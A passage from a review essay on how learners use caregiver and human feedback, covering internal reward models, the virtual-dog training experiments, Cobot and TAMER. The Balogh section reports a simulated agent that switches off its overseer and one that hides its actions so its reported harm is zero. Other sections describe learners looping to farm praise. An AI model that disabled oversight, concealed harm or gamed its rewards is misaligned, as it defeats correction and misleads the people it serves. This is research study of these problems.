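A young learner can't know how useful a better reward model will be in a future it hasn't seen. The paper suggests that cultural evolution could set the length of stay instead, by favouring groups whose children stay for about the right time. None of the simulations tests this. The rule also assumes that the benefit of extra feedback shrinks steadily. If a reward model is nearly useless until it is accurate enough to prevent loops, early feedback brings little benefit, and a learner following the rule would leave just before the feedback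 became useful. A more accurate copy of the caregiver's values also helps only if those values are good for the learner.

### Less consistent caregivers

The simulated caregiver gives exactly 0.4 for every green square and nothing for anything else. Real caregivers are less consistent. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average reward for a given state and action, so if a caregiver gives 0.2 and 0.6 equally often for the same thing, the model still learns to predict 0.4. But averaging can't remove a consistent bias. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers evaluators who reward whatever confirms the agent's existing preferences. A model trained on their rewards would learn that bias along with whatever they meant to teach.

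Caregivers also change their standards. *Less is More* (2025) describes a simulated caregiver who at first accepts vague pointing at an object and becomes stricter each time the infant succeeds. The infant learned faster this way than with a caregiver who was strict from the start. But if the internal reward model stores all those rewards, and half the vague attempts earned 0.4 and the other half earned nothing, it would predict 0.2 for vague pointing. The learner would then keep getting partial credit for something its caregiver no longer accepts.

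Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, tried a similar method with the responses of real parents. They trained small language models on speech addressed to children, then trained separate reward models to predict different kinds of parental response to what a child says. They used each reward model to train a copy of the language model. One reward favored sentences whose structure parents tend to reuse, as when a child says "I eat" and the parent answers "Mommy eats too". It raised the estimated chance that a model's sentence was grammatical by 7.7 percentage points in models first trained on a million words, and by 6.0 points in those first trained on ten million. Rewarding sentences that tend to get a warm response lowered it by 3.8 and 3.1 points, respectively.

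Parents presumably don't respond warmly only to grammatical speech, so a model that predicts warmth will teach something other than grammar, in this case longer utterances. None of the rewards based on parents' responses reliably improved the language models' scores on standard tests that compare a grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one. Some kinds of feedback improved the utterances the models produced, but it is unclear whether the models learned any grammar they could apply elsewhere.

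More feedback always helps Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner, because it makes the reward model more accurate. The toddlers who received toy cubes for helping, however, helped less once the cubes stopped. The simulation could not have produced that result, because its learner has no liking for green squares that a reward could weaken and doesn't infer why it is walking to them. It also treats a cube and a thank-you as the same kind of number, although thanks did not significantly reduce the toddlers' helping.

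Some researchers reject numerical rewards altogether. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats approval and disapproval as information that a learner hears or remembers, which makes some behaviour more or less likely in similar situations. The learner must also learn from its surroundings what counts as approval. On this account, a caregiver's influence could last through the learner's memory, without an internal reward.

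### Learners that have stopped learning

A much simpler way to keep the behaviour is to stop training when the caregiver leaves. The learner's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) then stay fixed, which freezes its policy. It keeps walking to green squares even though it has no internal reward and incurs a penalty of 0.045 a step.

Many AI systems keep their learned behaviour after the rewards stop. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that this happens when developers deploy a language model trained with rewards. The model acts as though pleasing the user mattered to it, but without the wish to fit in or the fear of losing someone's affection that might lead a person to act the same way.

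This weakens the evidence from the paper's most striking graph, in which one learner collapses after the caregiver leaves and the other keeps performing. A third learner with fixed weights would also have kept performing, without needing any reward. The experiment with five blocks is better evidence for the internal reward, because the learner with fixed weights did worse there. So the model matters for learners that have to keep learning after their caregiver has left, such as children or a robot that must adapt to a new house.

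Even a learner that keeps learning may not need an internal reward if its surroundings reward the same behaviour. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners searching a maze for rewards. The learners could watch an expert for ten episodes, then searched alone for ten more with the rewards still in place. Some learners had raised their estimate of an action's expected return whenever they saw the expert take it, and their performance stayed stable. Others had only been drawn towards the expert's location. Those that also lacked a map of the maze did worse after the expert left than similar learners that had never had an expert. They had relied on being led and learned little about the places the expert didn't go.

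When Keßler and colleagues swapped two of the rewards after the expert left, the raised estimates became misleading and performance dropped at first, but learners that had built a map of the maze recovered. An internal reward model cannot recover in this way if the caregiver's wishes change while she is away, because it gets no new information about them.

### Reward that is missing and reward that is unseen

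As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or direct extension of the paper. But other researchers have worked on closely related problems, and some describe the caregiver's absence differently.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) considers a robot that waters plants and learns from its owners' approval. The plants still need water when the owners are away. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) explains that in this kind of problem the agent still receives the reward for a good action even when it can't observe that reward, so the missing reward is unknown, not zero. The ordinary learner in the grid was right to stop because its reward really had gone, but a watering robot that stopped would be making a mistake.

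In the experiment, the robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for overwatering and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It could ask to be monitored, which let it see its reward for that step but cost another 0.2. The best plan was to ask while learning and then stop. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared three ways to handle the steps without a visible reward:

| What the robot did with unseen rewards | What it learned to do |
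|---|---|
| Counted them as zero | Kept asking to be monitored all the time |
| Ignored those steps when learning | Asked to be monitored only when watering |
| Predicted them with a learned reward model | Soon stopped asking and watered the plants well |

If unseen rewards count as zero, watering a dry plant appears to earn 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it, so the robot has a reason to keep giving up reward to be monitored. The reward model removes that reason by predicting the reward the robot can no longer see. This is good support for the idea of predicting unseen rewards, in a larger world than Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's and with a learner that can choose when to be monitored.

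A caregiver's approval can be evidence that an action is good for some other reason, or it can be the only reason to do it. If praise tells a child that sharing makes her friend happy, sharing still makes the friend happy after the child's father leaves, and her estimate of that happiness can be right or wrong. If praise was all that sharing ever brought her, she has nothing left to estimate, and an internal reward gives her a new reason to share. The grid simulation is like the second case, since a green square matters only because the caregiver liked it.

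In the watering experiments, too, learned reward models sometimes predicted rewards in situations that did not deserve them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling make the robot cautious by training several reward models and improving the policy's average result under the few models where it does worst. This might also have helped the learner that went round in loops. If only one model in ten mistakenly predicts a reward for turning left in a corner, the models with the lowest predictions give no reward for it, so the learner no longer gains by spinning there. Caution won't help where all the models make the same mistake. Some rewards may also never be visible, a case that *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) addresses.

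### Values that a larger reward can outbid

In the grid, only the small penalty for walking counts against pursuing the caregiver's goal, and an internal reward of 0.4 easily outweighs it. But if the learner could get a reward of 1 from the environment by spending the same time on something else, it would do that instead, however accurately it had learned what its caregiver wanted.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studies a "mother" network that teaches a "child" network to look after people. In a small simulated world, people get thirsty and ask for water, while the child also gets rewards from a task of its own. Bringing water earns a token of thanks worth 3. If failing to help also carries a penalty of 10, the child still neglects people once its own task is worth more than 13. A penalty of 1,000 raises that threshold to 1,003, and no fixed penalty is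 enough if the reward from the child's own task can grow without limit.

Balogh instead keeps care out of the total. The child learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable it is for the person it affects. It may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5, or among the highest-scoring ones if none reaches that level. It chooses between these based on its own reward. In one test, the mother left, new people appeared, and the child's own reward rose from 2 to 60. Harm stayed at the unavoidable level in all five runs.

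This protection depends heavily on the designer. People write the list of harms by hand, the child needs a correct model of what its actions lead to, and its own reward must not be able to change the scores. Balogh also notes that the certified version of the system preserves a wrong set of scores just as well as a right one. In another test, where the scores reflected only an action's immediate consequences, one run in five kept causing avoidable harm. Doing something else while the water was poisoned looked harmless, but it left too little time to replace the water and help safely. The grid learner can use a model of immediate reward because its policy adds up rewards over future steps, but a rule that checks each action separately needs another way to account for later consequences.

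Whether a value should outweigh every other consideration depends on the value. A child who would keep sharing her toys however much it hurt her values sharing too much. Not poisoning people is a better candidate for an absolute rule.

Balogh also lets the learner interfere with its teacher, which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner can't do. In one version, the child can switch the mother off to pursue its own task without interruption. It prefers to do this when the reward from being thanked for helping is less than about 0.82 times the reward for a step of its own task. In another, the child can hide what it has done. A child whose scores came from reports learned that hiding was acceptable, because the reports always indicated that everything was fine. It caused 22 times the unavoidable level of harm, though its reported harm was zero. A child that judged harm by the person's actual condition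 did not make this mistake. The internal social reward model learns from what the caregiver approves of, so if a learner can deceive its caregiver, the model will learn to reward the deception.

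## People training virtual dogs: praise as reward or as information

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner treats approval as a reward to collect, so it needs a second network to supply approval once its caregiver leaves. In *Social Is Special*, Ho and colleagues argue that praise between people works more like a message, which the listener can keep using after the speaker leaves.

### Three ways to take praise

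Suppose again that a father praises his daughter for sharing. She could learn any of three things from him, and each leads to different behaviour when he stops:

| How she takes the praise | What she learns | What happens when the praise stops |
|---|---|---|
| As a reward to collect | Sharing earns praise | She unlearns sharing |
| As information about which actions lead to good outcomes | Sharing leads to something she would like | She keeps sharing, at least until she has had time to find the benefit |
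| As evidence of what her father finds rewarding, which she adopts | Sharing is good in itself | She keeps sharing and looks for new ways to do it |

A girl who takes praise as information learns nothing from her father's silence, so her estimate of sharing's value doesn't change. But Ho and colleagues expect the estimate to fall if she keeps sharing and never discovers what it was good for.

The argument for adopting someone else's rewards is evolutionary. If the healthiest adults a child knows enjoy avocados, she may benefit from enjoying them too, long before she could find out how they affect her health. The same openness would also let her pick up bad tastes.

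A learner who looks for the meaning of feedback can also learn more from each piece of it. In one of Ho and colleagues' examples, a toddler climbs onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny butcher's knife. His mother scolds him for climbing. If he asks himself why, he can work out that getting onto the counter and playing with the knife are also bad, because the climb was leading to them. This inference depends on guessing her reasons correctly, since he might equally decide that she doesn't like people standing on chairs.

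There is less evidence that children adopt rewards from praise. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Cooke and colleagues in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards stopped, these children still ate more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. They seem to have acquired a taste for the vegetable, but stickers worked as well as praise, and a sticker conveys little information. The rewards may have just got the children to eat enough of the vegetable to grow used to it.

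### Two learners on a garden path

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people who give praise expect the learner to collect it as a reward or interpret it as information. They asked participants to train virtual dogs.

The dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden that the dog must stay out of. After each step, the owner gives feedback on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (a few treats). A scolding counts as −0.5, doing nothing as 0, and praise as 0.5.

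Ho and colleagues defined two kinds of learner that could receive this feedback. A *reward-maximizing* learner treats the feedback as its reward and takes the action with the highest expected return, discounting later feedback by γ.

An *action-signalling* learner tries to work out the target policy, meaning the move the owner wants on every tile. This grid has 2,592 possible policies. The learner gives each one a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, which favours the hypotheses that best predict the evidence, in this case the owner's responses f₁, f₂ and so on:

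P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(f₁ | policy) × P(f₂ | policy) × …

It then makes the move that is most likely to be right. The likelihood of feedback f is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the last move was right and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it was wrong. For praise of 0.5, these likelihoods are 0.73 and 0.27.

On the first tile the dog can only go up or right, so a learner with no initial preference gives each move a probability of 50%. One "good dog" for going up raises the probability of up to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. If the owner then does nothing, the likelihood of that silence is 0.5 whether the move was correct or incorrect, so the probability stays at 88% no matter how long the silence lasts.

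Silence never makes this learner unlearn what it has learned, but only because of two assumptions in its design. First, its formula treats silence as equally likely after right and wrong moves, whereas a pupil whose teacher praises every correct answer would soon take silence to mean a mistake. Second, the learner does whatever it infers the owner wants, without needing a reason. In Grusec and Goodnow's terms, it has to perceive the message, but its acceptance of the message is built in.

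### A loop that earns praise

Suppose an owner praises each correct step, scolds the dog for being in the garden and praises it for coming out again. That all seems sensible, but look at what the dog can earn by walking in a circle:

| Step | Move | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Up to the corner | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Right, to the tile beside the house | +0.5 | 1.5 |
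| 4 | Down into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Down, still in the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Left, out of the garden and back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is back where it started and has gained 1.0, so this is a positive reward cycle. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid, such cycles came from errors in an undertrained reward model, but here the owner creates one by giving exactly the feedback she intended.

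The dog can also take a quicker loop. From the tile beside the house, it can step down into the garden, left onto the path, up to the corner and right to the first tile, which earns −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 in four steps. Suppose entering the house earns treats worth 1 and ends the day. With γ = 0.9, repeating this loop forever is worth about 2.09, so a reward-maximizing dog never goes in. An action-signalling dog given the same feedback learns the way to the house, because it uses the praise only to work out which moves are right.

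Engineers have made the same mistake. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Giving extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal is called *shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do it without creating loops. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, and the learner's extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

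F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the reward is just the change in score. If a dog walks from state 0 through states 1 to n and back to state 0, its extra rewards add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ₀ − Φₙ) = 0

because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

For example, the four path tiles could have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order, and each garden tile a score of −1. The dog then earns +1, +1, +1, −4, 0 and +1 on the six-step loop, which adds up to zero. The owner can still praise the dog for leaving the garden, but she has to punish it for entering by enough to cancel everything it has earned. If the worst punishment available is a shock of −1, praise for each step along the path can be no more than 0.25.

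With discounting, the extra rewards from an endless walk add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever route the learner takes. This kind of shaping therefore doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, no other kind of added reward can be guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the particular environment.

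The guarantee only covers a goal that the learner's rewards already favour, so the owner must also reward the dog for reaching the house. She also has to remember all the scores correctly while responding to a moving dog. Ho and colleagues point out that this gets harder as tasks grow, since each reward for progress needs enough punishment elsewhere to balance it.

### Feedback on single steps

In Experiment 1a, 39 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched 24 different dogs take one step each. Together, the dogs made every possible move on the grid. The participants' task was to train the dogs to go into the house by staying on the path and out of the garden.

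Ho and colleagues also asked participants which sequences of feedback a dog would like. Thirty-five of the 39 participants thought that two scoldings and four praises, the feedback in the six-step loop above, were better than nothing. The researchers combined these answers with the feedback participants had given to check who had created loops that they themselves thought a dog would enjoy. Thirty-six participants had created at least one. The average for the six-step loop was 1.20.

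In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report of the same experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found only one participant whose pattern of feedback suited a reward-maximizing dog.

The scale mixed physical feedback with words, so people might have meant treats as reward and "good dog" as information. Experiment 1b therefore gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only verbal feedback (from a harsh scolding to strong praise). 36 people using the physical scale and 35 using the verbal one gave feedback that contained loops. At least in this task, people used physical and verbal feedback in much the same way.

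### People who praised any permitted tile

When Ho and colleagues grouped the participants in Experiment 1a by their feedback, 15 of them fitted the action-signalling pattern, rewarding right moves and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 praised the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house, which neither theory had predicted. Most of this second group had understood the task, since 11 of them mentioned going to the house when they described it beforehand.

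Their feedback is even worse for a reward-maximizing dog, which can step back and forth between two path tiles and get praise every time. But it doesn't suit an action-signalling dog either. If the dog is halfway up the left side and gets equal praise for going up and for going down, it can't tell which way its owner wants it to go.

Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the route to the house later, or may have expected the dog to sort tiles into path and garden by itself. In either case, the praise would still be a message, but it would mean roughly "you're allowed here" rather than "that was the right move", and a learner has to know which one its teacher means. The experiment is good evidence that people don't design praise for a far-sighted reward maximizer, but weaker evidence for the particular kind of communication in the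 formal model, which described fewer than half of the participants.

### Feedback for a dog that improves

Owners usually know their dogs and might give less praise as a dog gets better. If they reduced it enough, the loops would disappear. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained one dog over eight "game days". The dog followed a script and improved whatever they did, but all of them believed it was responding to them at least a little. The dog walked straight to the house on days six and seven, then went round the six-step loop on day eight.

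The loop still earned an average of 0.67, and according to Ho and colleagues' first report, 24 of the 37 participants gave it a positive total. Participants had only slightly reduced their praise for correct steps.

Experiment 2b gave another 41 people more time to cut back on praise by having the dog perform perfectly for seven days before the loop. Average feedback for the loop fell to 0.19, not significantly different from zero. People still praised correct steps along the path, at an estimated 0.43.

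Ho and colleagues take the remaining praise as evidence of communication, because an owner who wanted to eliminate the loop could have done so much faster. That seems fair, but the decline in praise is harder to interpret. Owners might praise less because they see praise as a reward and are weaning the dog off it, or because they see it as information and have little reason to repeat it to a dog that knows the way.

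The decline in praise would not hurt an action-signalling dog, because even faint praise slightly confirms what it already believes. But for a reward-maximizing dog, each reduction would lower the expected return of walking along the path.

### Learners that really respond

A scripted dog can't exploit its owner's mistakes. In Experiments 3a, 3b and 3c, 540 people taught learners that changed their behaviour in response to the feedback. Each person taught one learner for ten days of up to ten steps, and Ho and colleagues assigned people to one of six versions:

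- Four were reward maximizers. Two of these learned by trial and error, and two could plan ahead using a map of the grid. Within each pair, one started with neutral expectations about untried moves and the other with optimistic ones.
- Two were action-signalling learners with different assumptions about what an owner might want. One considered every policy equally likely, and the other considered only policies that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral.

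The dogs in Experiment 3a made a random move 20% of the time. Those in Experiment 3b never did, which made it easier to see what they had learned. Experiment 3c replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old boy with muddy feet, who had to get to the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet. The feedback for Alex ranged from harsh scolding to high praise.

People taught every type of learner to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably completed the task. The reward maximizers tended to linger on the path to collect praise. In Experiment 3a, the learners that could plan did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding and exploiting loops that earned them repeated praise.

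People did not respond by cutting their praise. In Experiment 3a, they praised correct steps by planning dogs slightly more than the same steps by trial-and-error dogs. In Experiment 3b, they praised reward-maximizing dogs more than action-signalling dogs for correct steps near the end of the path. A person watching a dog turn back just before the house might well think it needs encouragement.

Ho and colleagues also tested the six learners with simulated teachers. One teacher punished the dog for entering the garden or walking backwards, and rewarded it only when it reached the house. This worked with all six learners. Another teacher praised every correct step, which worked mainly with the action-signalling learners. The human participants kept to this second style, even though the researchers had told them that their bonus depended on how well the learner did alone afterwards.

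### Impatient dogs

Ho and colleagues noted in their 2015 report that the two kinds of learner behave differently only if the reward maximizer gives enough weight to future feedback. In the four-step loop, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the value of circling forever from 2.09 to about 0.81. Entering the house is worth 1, so the dog now goes in. If γ is 0, the dog considers only the feedback for its next step, and praising every correct step trains it well. TAMER, a method for training robots, uses much the same approach.

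Another possible explanation for what people did is that they thought a dog repeats whatever has just earned it a treat. This theory of reinforcement is quite common, and it leads to the same feedback as the communication theory.

Some results count against it. Most participants thought a dog would accept two scoldings along with four praises, so they didn't think it cared only about the next response. But a dog can like a sequence of feedback overall without being able to plan how to get it. The people in Experiment 3 also had up to ten days to notice that their dog was circling, but they didn't change how they trained it. This may be because they meant their feedback as messages, or because they mistook the circling for slow learning.

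Stopping the feedback would distinguish the two theories. A learner that treats praise as reward and gives little weight to future rewards would unlearn the path, while one that treats praise as information about which actions are right would keep walking to the house. The researchers had told participants to expect a test of how the dog did alone, but the published results cover only the training.

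### Punishment that costs nothing

Another way to separate message from reward is to use feedback that has meaning but does no harm. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates disapproval. This is hard to explain if people think of punishment only as negative reward, however patient they believe the learner to be.

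*Punishment*, an earlier summary of the research by the same team, reports that people sometimes prefer costless punishment. It also reports that people expect an offender to learn more when the punishment's message is easy to work out. These findings are about what people expect, and offenders may behave differently. For example, a driver who gets a stern letter instead of a fine will understand it but may still speed.

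Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, showed 243 online participants 64 objects instead of a dog and a path. The objects differed in six features, such as shape and colour. One was worth 100 points and the rest were worth 1 point each. Participants knew which object was valuable and had to guide a learner to it using only ratings from "very bad" to "very good".

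The learner was a program. Its second choice had the right shape, and its third had the right shape and colour. Its fourth choice always had two features right, but which two depended on the version:

| What the learner got right on its fourth choice | Average feedback (from −2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Shape, which it had already got right twice, and pattern | −0.27 |
| Colour, which it had got right once, and pattern | −0.93 |
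| Tone and pattern, both for the first time | −1.32 |

All three choices were worth 1 point and were equally similar to the target, so a teacher who rated only the object should have rated them the same. But people were harshest with the learner that had dropped both features it had already got right. In theory that learner should have received the best feedback, because it had two newly correct features for its teacher to confirm, more than the other learners had. Sarin and Cushman think people first want to establish common ground by making sure the learner has understood what they have already tried to teach. If so, people were responding to the learner's apparent beliefs as well as its latest choice, which neither of the formal dog learners allows for.

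### From teachers to learners

These experiments studied how people teach, using only programs as learners. Ho and colleagues argue that children and dogs probably interpret praise as communication, because people manage to teach them with feedback that works badly on reward maximizers. But a lot of everyday training concerns a single act, such as sitting on command, where learners that maximize praise and learners that interpret it behave alike. Real dogs also get tired and hungry, which makes endless circling less attractive to them than to the virtual dogs, whose only rewards came from their owner's feedback.

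The researchers also designed the garden path to contain tempting loops, and used the same layout in every experiment. They leave the question of how often such loops occur in ordinary homes to future work. The participants knew that the dogs weren't real, so they had less reason to worry about giving a shock or spoiling a pet.

Research on animals casts further doubt on the argument about dogs. Adult meerkats give their pups disabled scorpions to practise on, but Ho and colleagues found little good evidence that animals teach one another by reward and punishment. They think this is because most animals are poor at working out what a teacher means. Dogs do respond to some human signals, such as eye contact, but this is much simpler than inferring a target policy.

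There is better evidence that people treat praise as information. In studies by Meyer and others, which Ho and colleagues describe, learners took praise well and criticism badly when they thought the teacher didn't know how able they were. When they thought the teacher did know, they took praise badly and criticism well. A pupil who gets warm praise for an easy sum may conclude that the teacher had low expectations. A learner that treated praise only as reward would respond well to it whatever it thought the teacher knew.

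This might also help explain why cubes reduced toddlers' helping and thanks didn't. Ho and colleagues point to an older distinction between rewards that people experience as controlling, which tend to weaken their interest in an activity, and rewards that they take as a sign they are doing well, which tend to strengthen it. A cube offered for handing back a dropped pen looks more like the first kind, and thanks more like the second, though 20-month-olds may not see them that way.

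A learner who looks for a message may still not find the one the teacher intended. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes experiments in which people read about an authority punishing someone in an imaginary society. How much the punishment changed their view of the act or the authority depended on their prior beliefs about both. A girl who already thinks her father favours her brother may take a scolding for not sharing as further proof of favouritism and learn little about sharing.

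## Robots and software agents trained by live human feedback

The people who trained virtual dogs kept praising correct steps, even when the dog was going in circles to collect the praise. Engineers who want ordinary users to train robots and software have to build learners that can cope with this kind of feedback. They have been trying to do so since at least 2000, and their systems behave quite differently once the trainer stops giving feedback.

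### A chat-room agent with 254 trainers

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a program that joined users in the virtual chat rooms of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game called a "roll call", or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands, and it also counted a hug as weak praise and a spank as weak punishment.

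Over five months in 2000, 254 users gave Cobot feedback on 3,171 of its actions. Most soon lost interest, with 218 giving feedback 20 times or fewer. One user, whom the researchers call User M, gave it 594 times. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of whoever was in the room. Its policy for User M was to start a roll call 99% of the time.

When User M arrived, Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls, and when User M left, it went back to a more even mix of actions. Cobot kept User M's policy for the next visit, but it did what User M liked only when User M was present. That suits a program meant to entertain whoever is there, but it would be a poor way to learn kindness, which shouldn't depend on who is watching.

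Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations other than a failure to learn. Users grew bored with things they had once enjoyed, and satisfied users stopped giving feedback. User M and another dedicated trainer both gave less feedback as Cobot learned what they wanted. A human trainer's silence can therefore mean that the trainer is satisfied, and a learner that counts silence as a reward of zero may unlearn behaviour its trainer is happy with.

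### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people use rewards in the way a standard learning algorithm is designed for. They asked 18 participants to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake by mixing flour and eggs in a bowl, moving the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Participants used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1 and could click on an object to show what a reward was about, but they couldn't tell Sophie what to do.

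The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but many participants also used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object Sophie had just used. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf. Since an empty bowl on a shelf doesn't reflect anything Sophie had accomplished, they probably meant something like "pick that up".

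Sophie's algorithm could not use such hints because it applied every reward to what had already happened. Suppose Sophie has just put down the spoon, and the trainer rewards the bowl to suggest using it next. The algorithm then raises its estimate of the value of putting down the spoon.

On average, about 70% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. They may have wanted to encourage the robot, or they may have given up on criticism because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

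Unlike Cobot's regular trainers, these participants gave more feedback as training went on. Some said they had realized their feedback was helping, even though Sophie didn't respond at once. The difference may be partly because Sophie still had a lot to learn, while Cobot was already doing what its regulars wanted.

When participants decided they had finished, an experimenter tested how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone. All but one had taught the task successfully. Because the test came straight after training, it doesn't show whether Sophie would still have baked cakes after a long period of learning without rewards.

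Thomaz and colleagues planned a new version with a separate mouse button for guidance, in which Sophie would also try to undo an action after criticism. *Sophie's Kitchen*, a short project summary from the MIT Media Lab, reports that agents designed around how people teach learn faster.

### TAMER predicts what will please the trainer

Sophie added up rewards over time, as reinforcement learners usually do. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed a method called TAMER that learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes whichever action it expects to please the trainer most right now. At each step, the agent does the following:

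1. It checks whether the trainer has given any feedback since the last step.
2. If so, it compares the feedback with its prediction for the action it took, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the error. If there was no feedback, it changes nothing.
3. It predicts the feedback for every action available in the new situation.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

For example, the agent might be playing Tetris and predict feedback of 0.5 for standing a piece on end and 0.2 for laying it flat. It stands the piece on end, and the trainer gives it −1. If it corrects half of the error, its prediction for that move falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.5) = −0.25, so next time it lays the piece flat. Knox and Stone found that the agent usually didn't need to explore at random, because punishment makes it try something else.

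Knox and Stone argue that the agent doesn't need to look ahead, because the human trainer has already done so. A trainer who scolds the agent for leaving a gap in the stack knows the gap will cause trouble later, so the agent can treat the scolding as a complete judgment of its move.

TAMER has to work out which action the trainer was judging. This was easy in Tetris, where the agent made less than one move a second. In a driving task where the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, people couldn't react quickly enough to judge single actions, so TAMER divided the credit for each response among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

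Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of 66 lines a game by their third game. Most methods without a trainer had barely begun to learn by then, although the best cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further. From the sixth game on, most agents played with a fixed policy. The agents kept what they had learned because TAMER ignores silence. Knox and Stone designed it that way because a silent trainer might be distracted or might have left satisfied. But the agents also couldn't improve on their own.

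TAMER's learned model of feedback resembles the internal social reward model, but TAMER acts directly on its predictions, while Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner uses its own predictions as rewards for further practice.

### How far ahead to look

Knox and Stone later asked whether an agent that learns from human feedback should ever look further ahead, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) and, at greater length, in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). They noticed that researchers had consistently made such agents short-sighted, with discount factors of 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for Sophie, and effectively 0 for TAMER. Designers who write their own reward functions rarely use a discount factor below 0.9.

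People's tendency to praise turned out to be a good reason for this. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a car up a hill, 45 gave more praise than punishment, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game. So much praise makes positive reward cycles hard to avoid. Knox and Stone modeled the recorded feedback of 19 people who had trained the car, then used the models to train new agents that weighted all future reward equally. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance.

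The trouble arises partly because these tasks end at the goal, after which the robot can earn no more praise. Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 can earn an average of 0.5 a step by going in circles. Circling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, while walking ten steps to the goal, with praise of 1 for each step, is worth only about 9.6. But if reaching the goal takes the robot back to the start, it can earn praise for the next trip as well. Walking to the goal repeatedly is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, twice as much as going in circles.

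Knox and Stone tested how far ahead agents should look when learning from human feedback. Online participants taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares. When the task ended at the water, agents that looked further ahead did worse. When the robot instead returned to the start and carried on, far-sighted agents with a discount factor of 0.99 learned about as well as short-sighted ones.

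The far-sighted agents also did better after training, when the researchers blocked the best route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way round, compared with one of 14 with a factor of 0.9 and none with a lower one. A short-sighted agent has learned which move its trainer likes on each square, which is little help when the path is blocked. Some of the far-sighted agents had apparently also learned that the water was worth reaching. This is closer to a value in the everyday sense, because it led them to do something their trainers had never praised.

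However, the agents might have lost this if they had kept learning after their trainers left. In this version, the model updated at every step and counted silence as zero, so without a trainer its predictions of praise would have drifted towards zero.

Looking ahead also took a lot of computation. The agent could recalculate the expected return of every square about 40 times a step, which is feasible for 30 squares but not for a complicated world. A more practical version that focused on nearby squares was much less successful, so Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted agents for applications at the time and far-sighted ones for research.

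### Feedback that depends on what the learner did before

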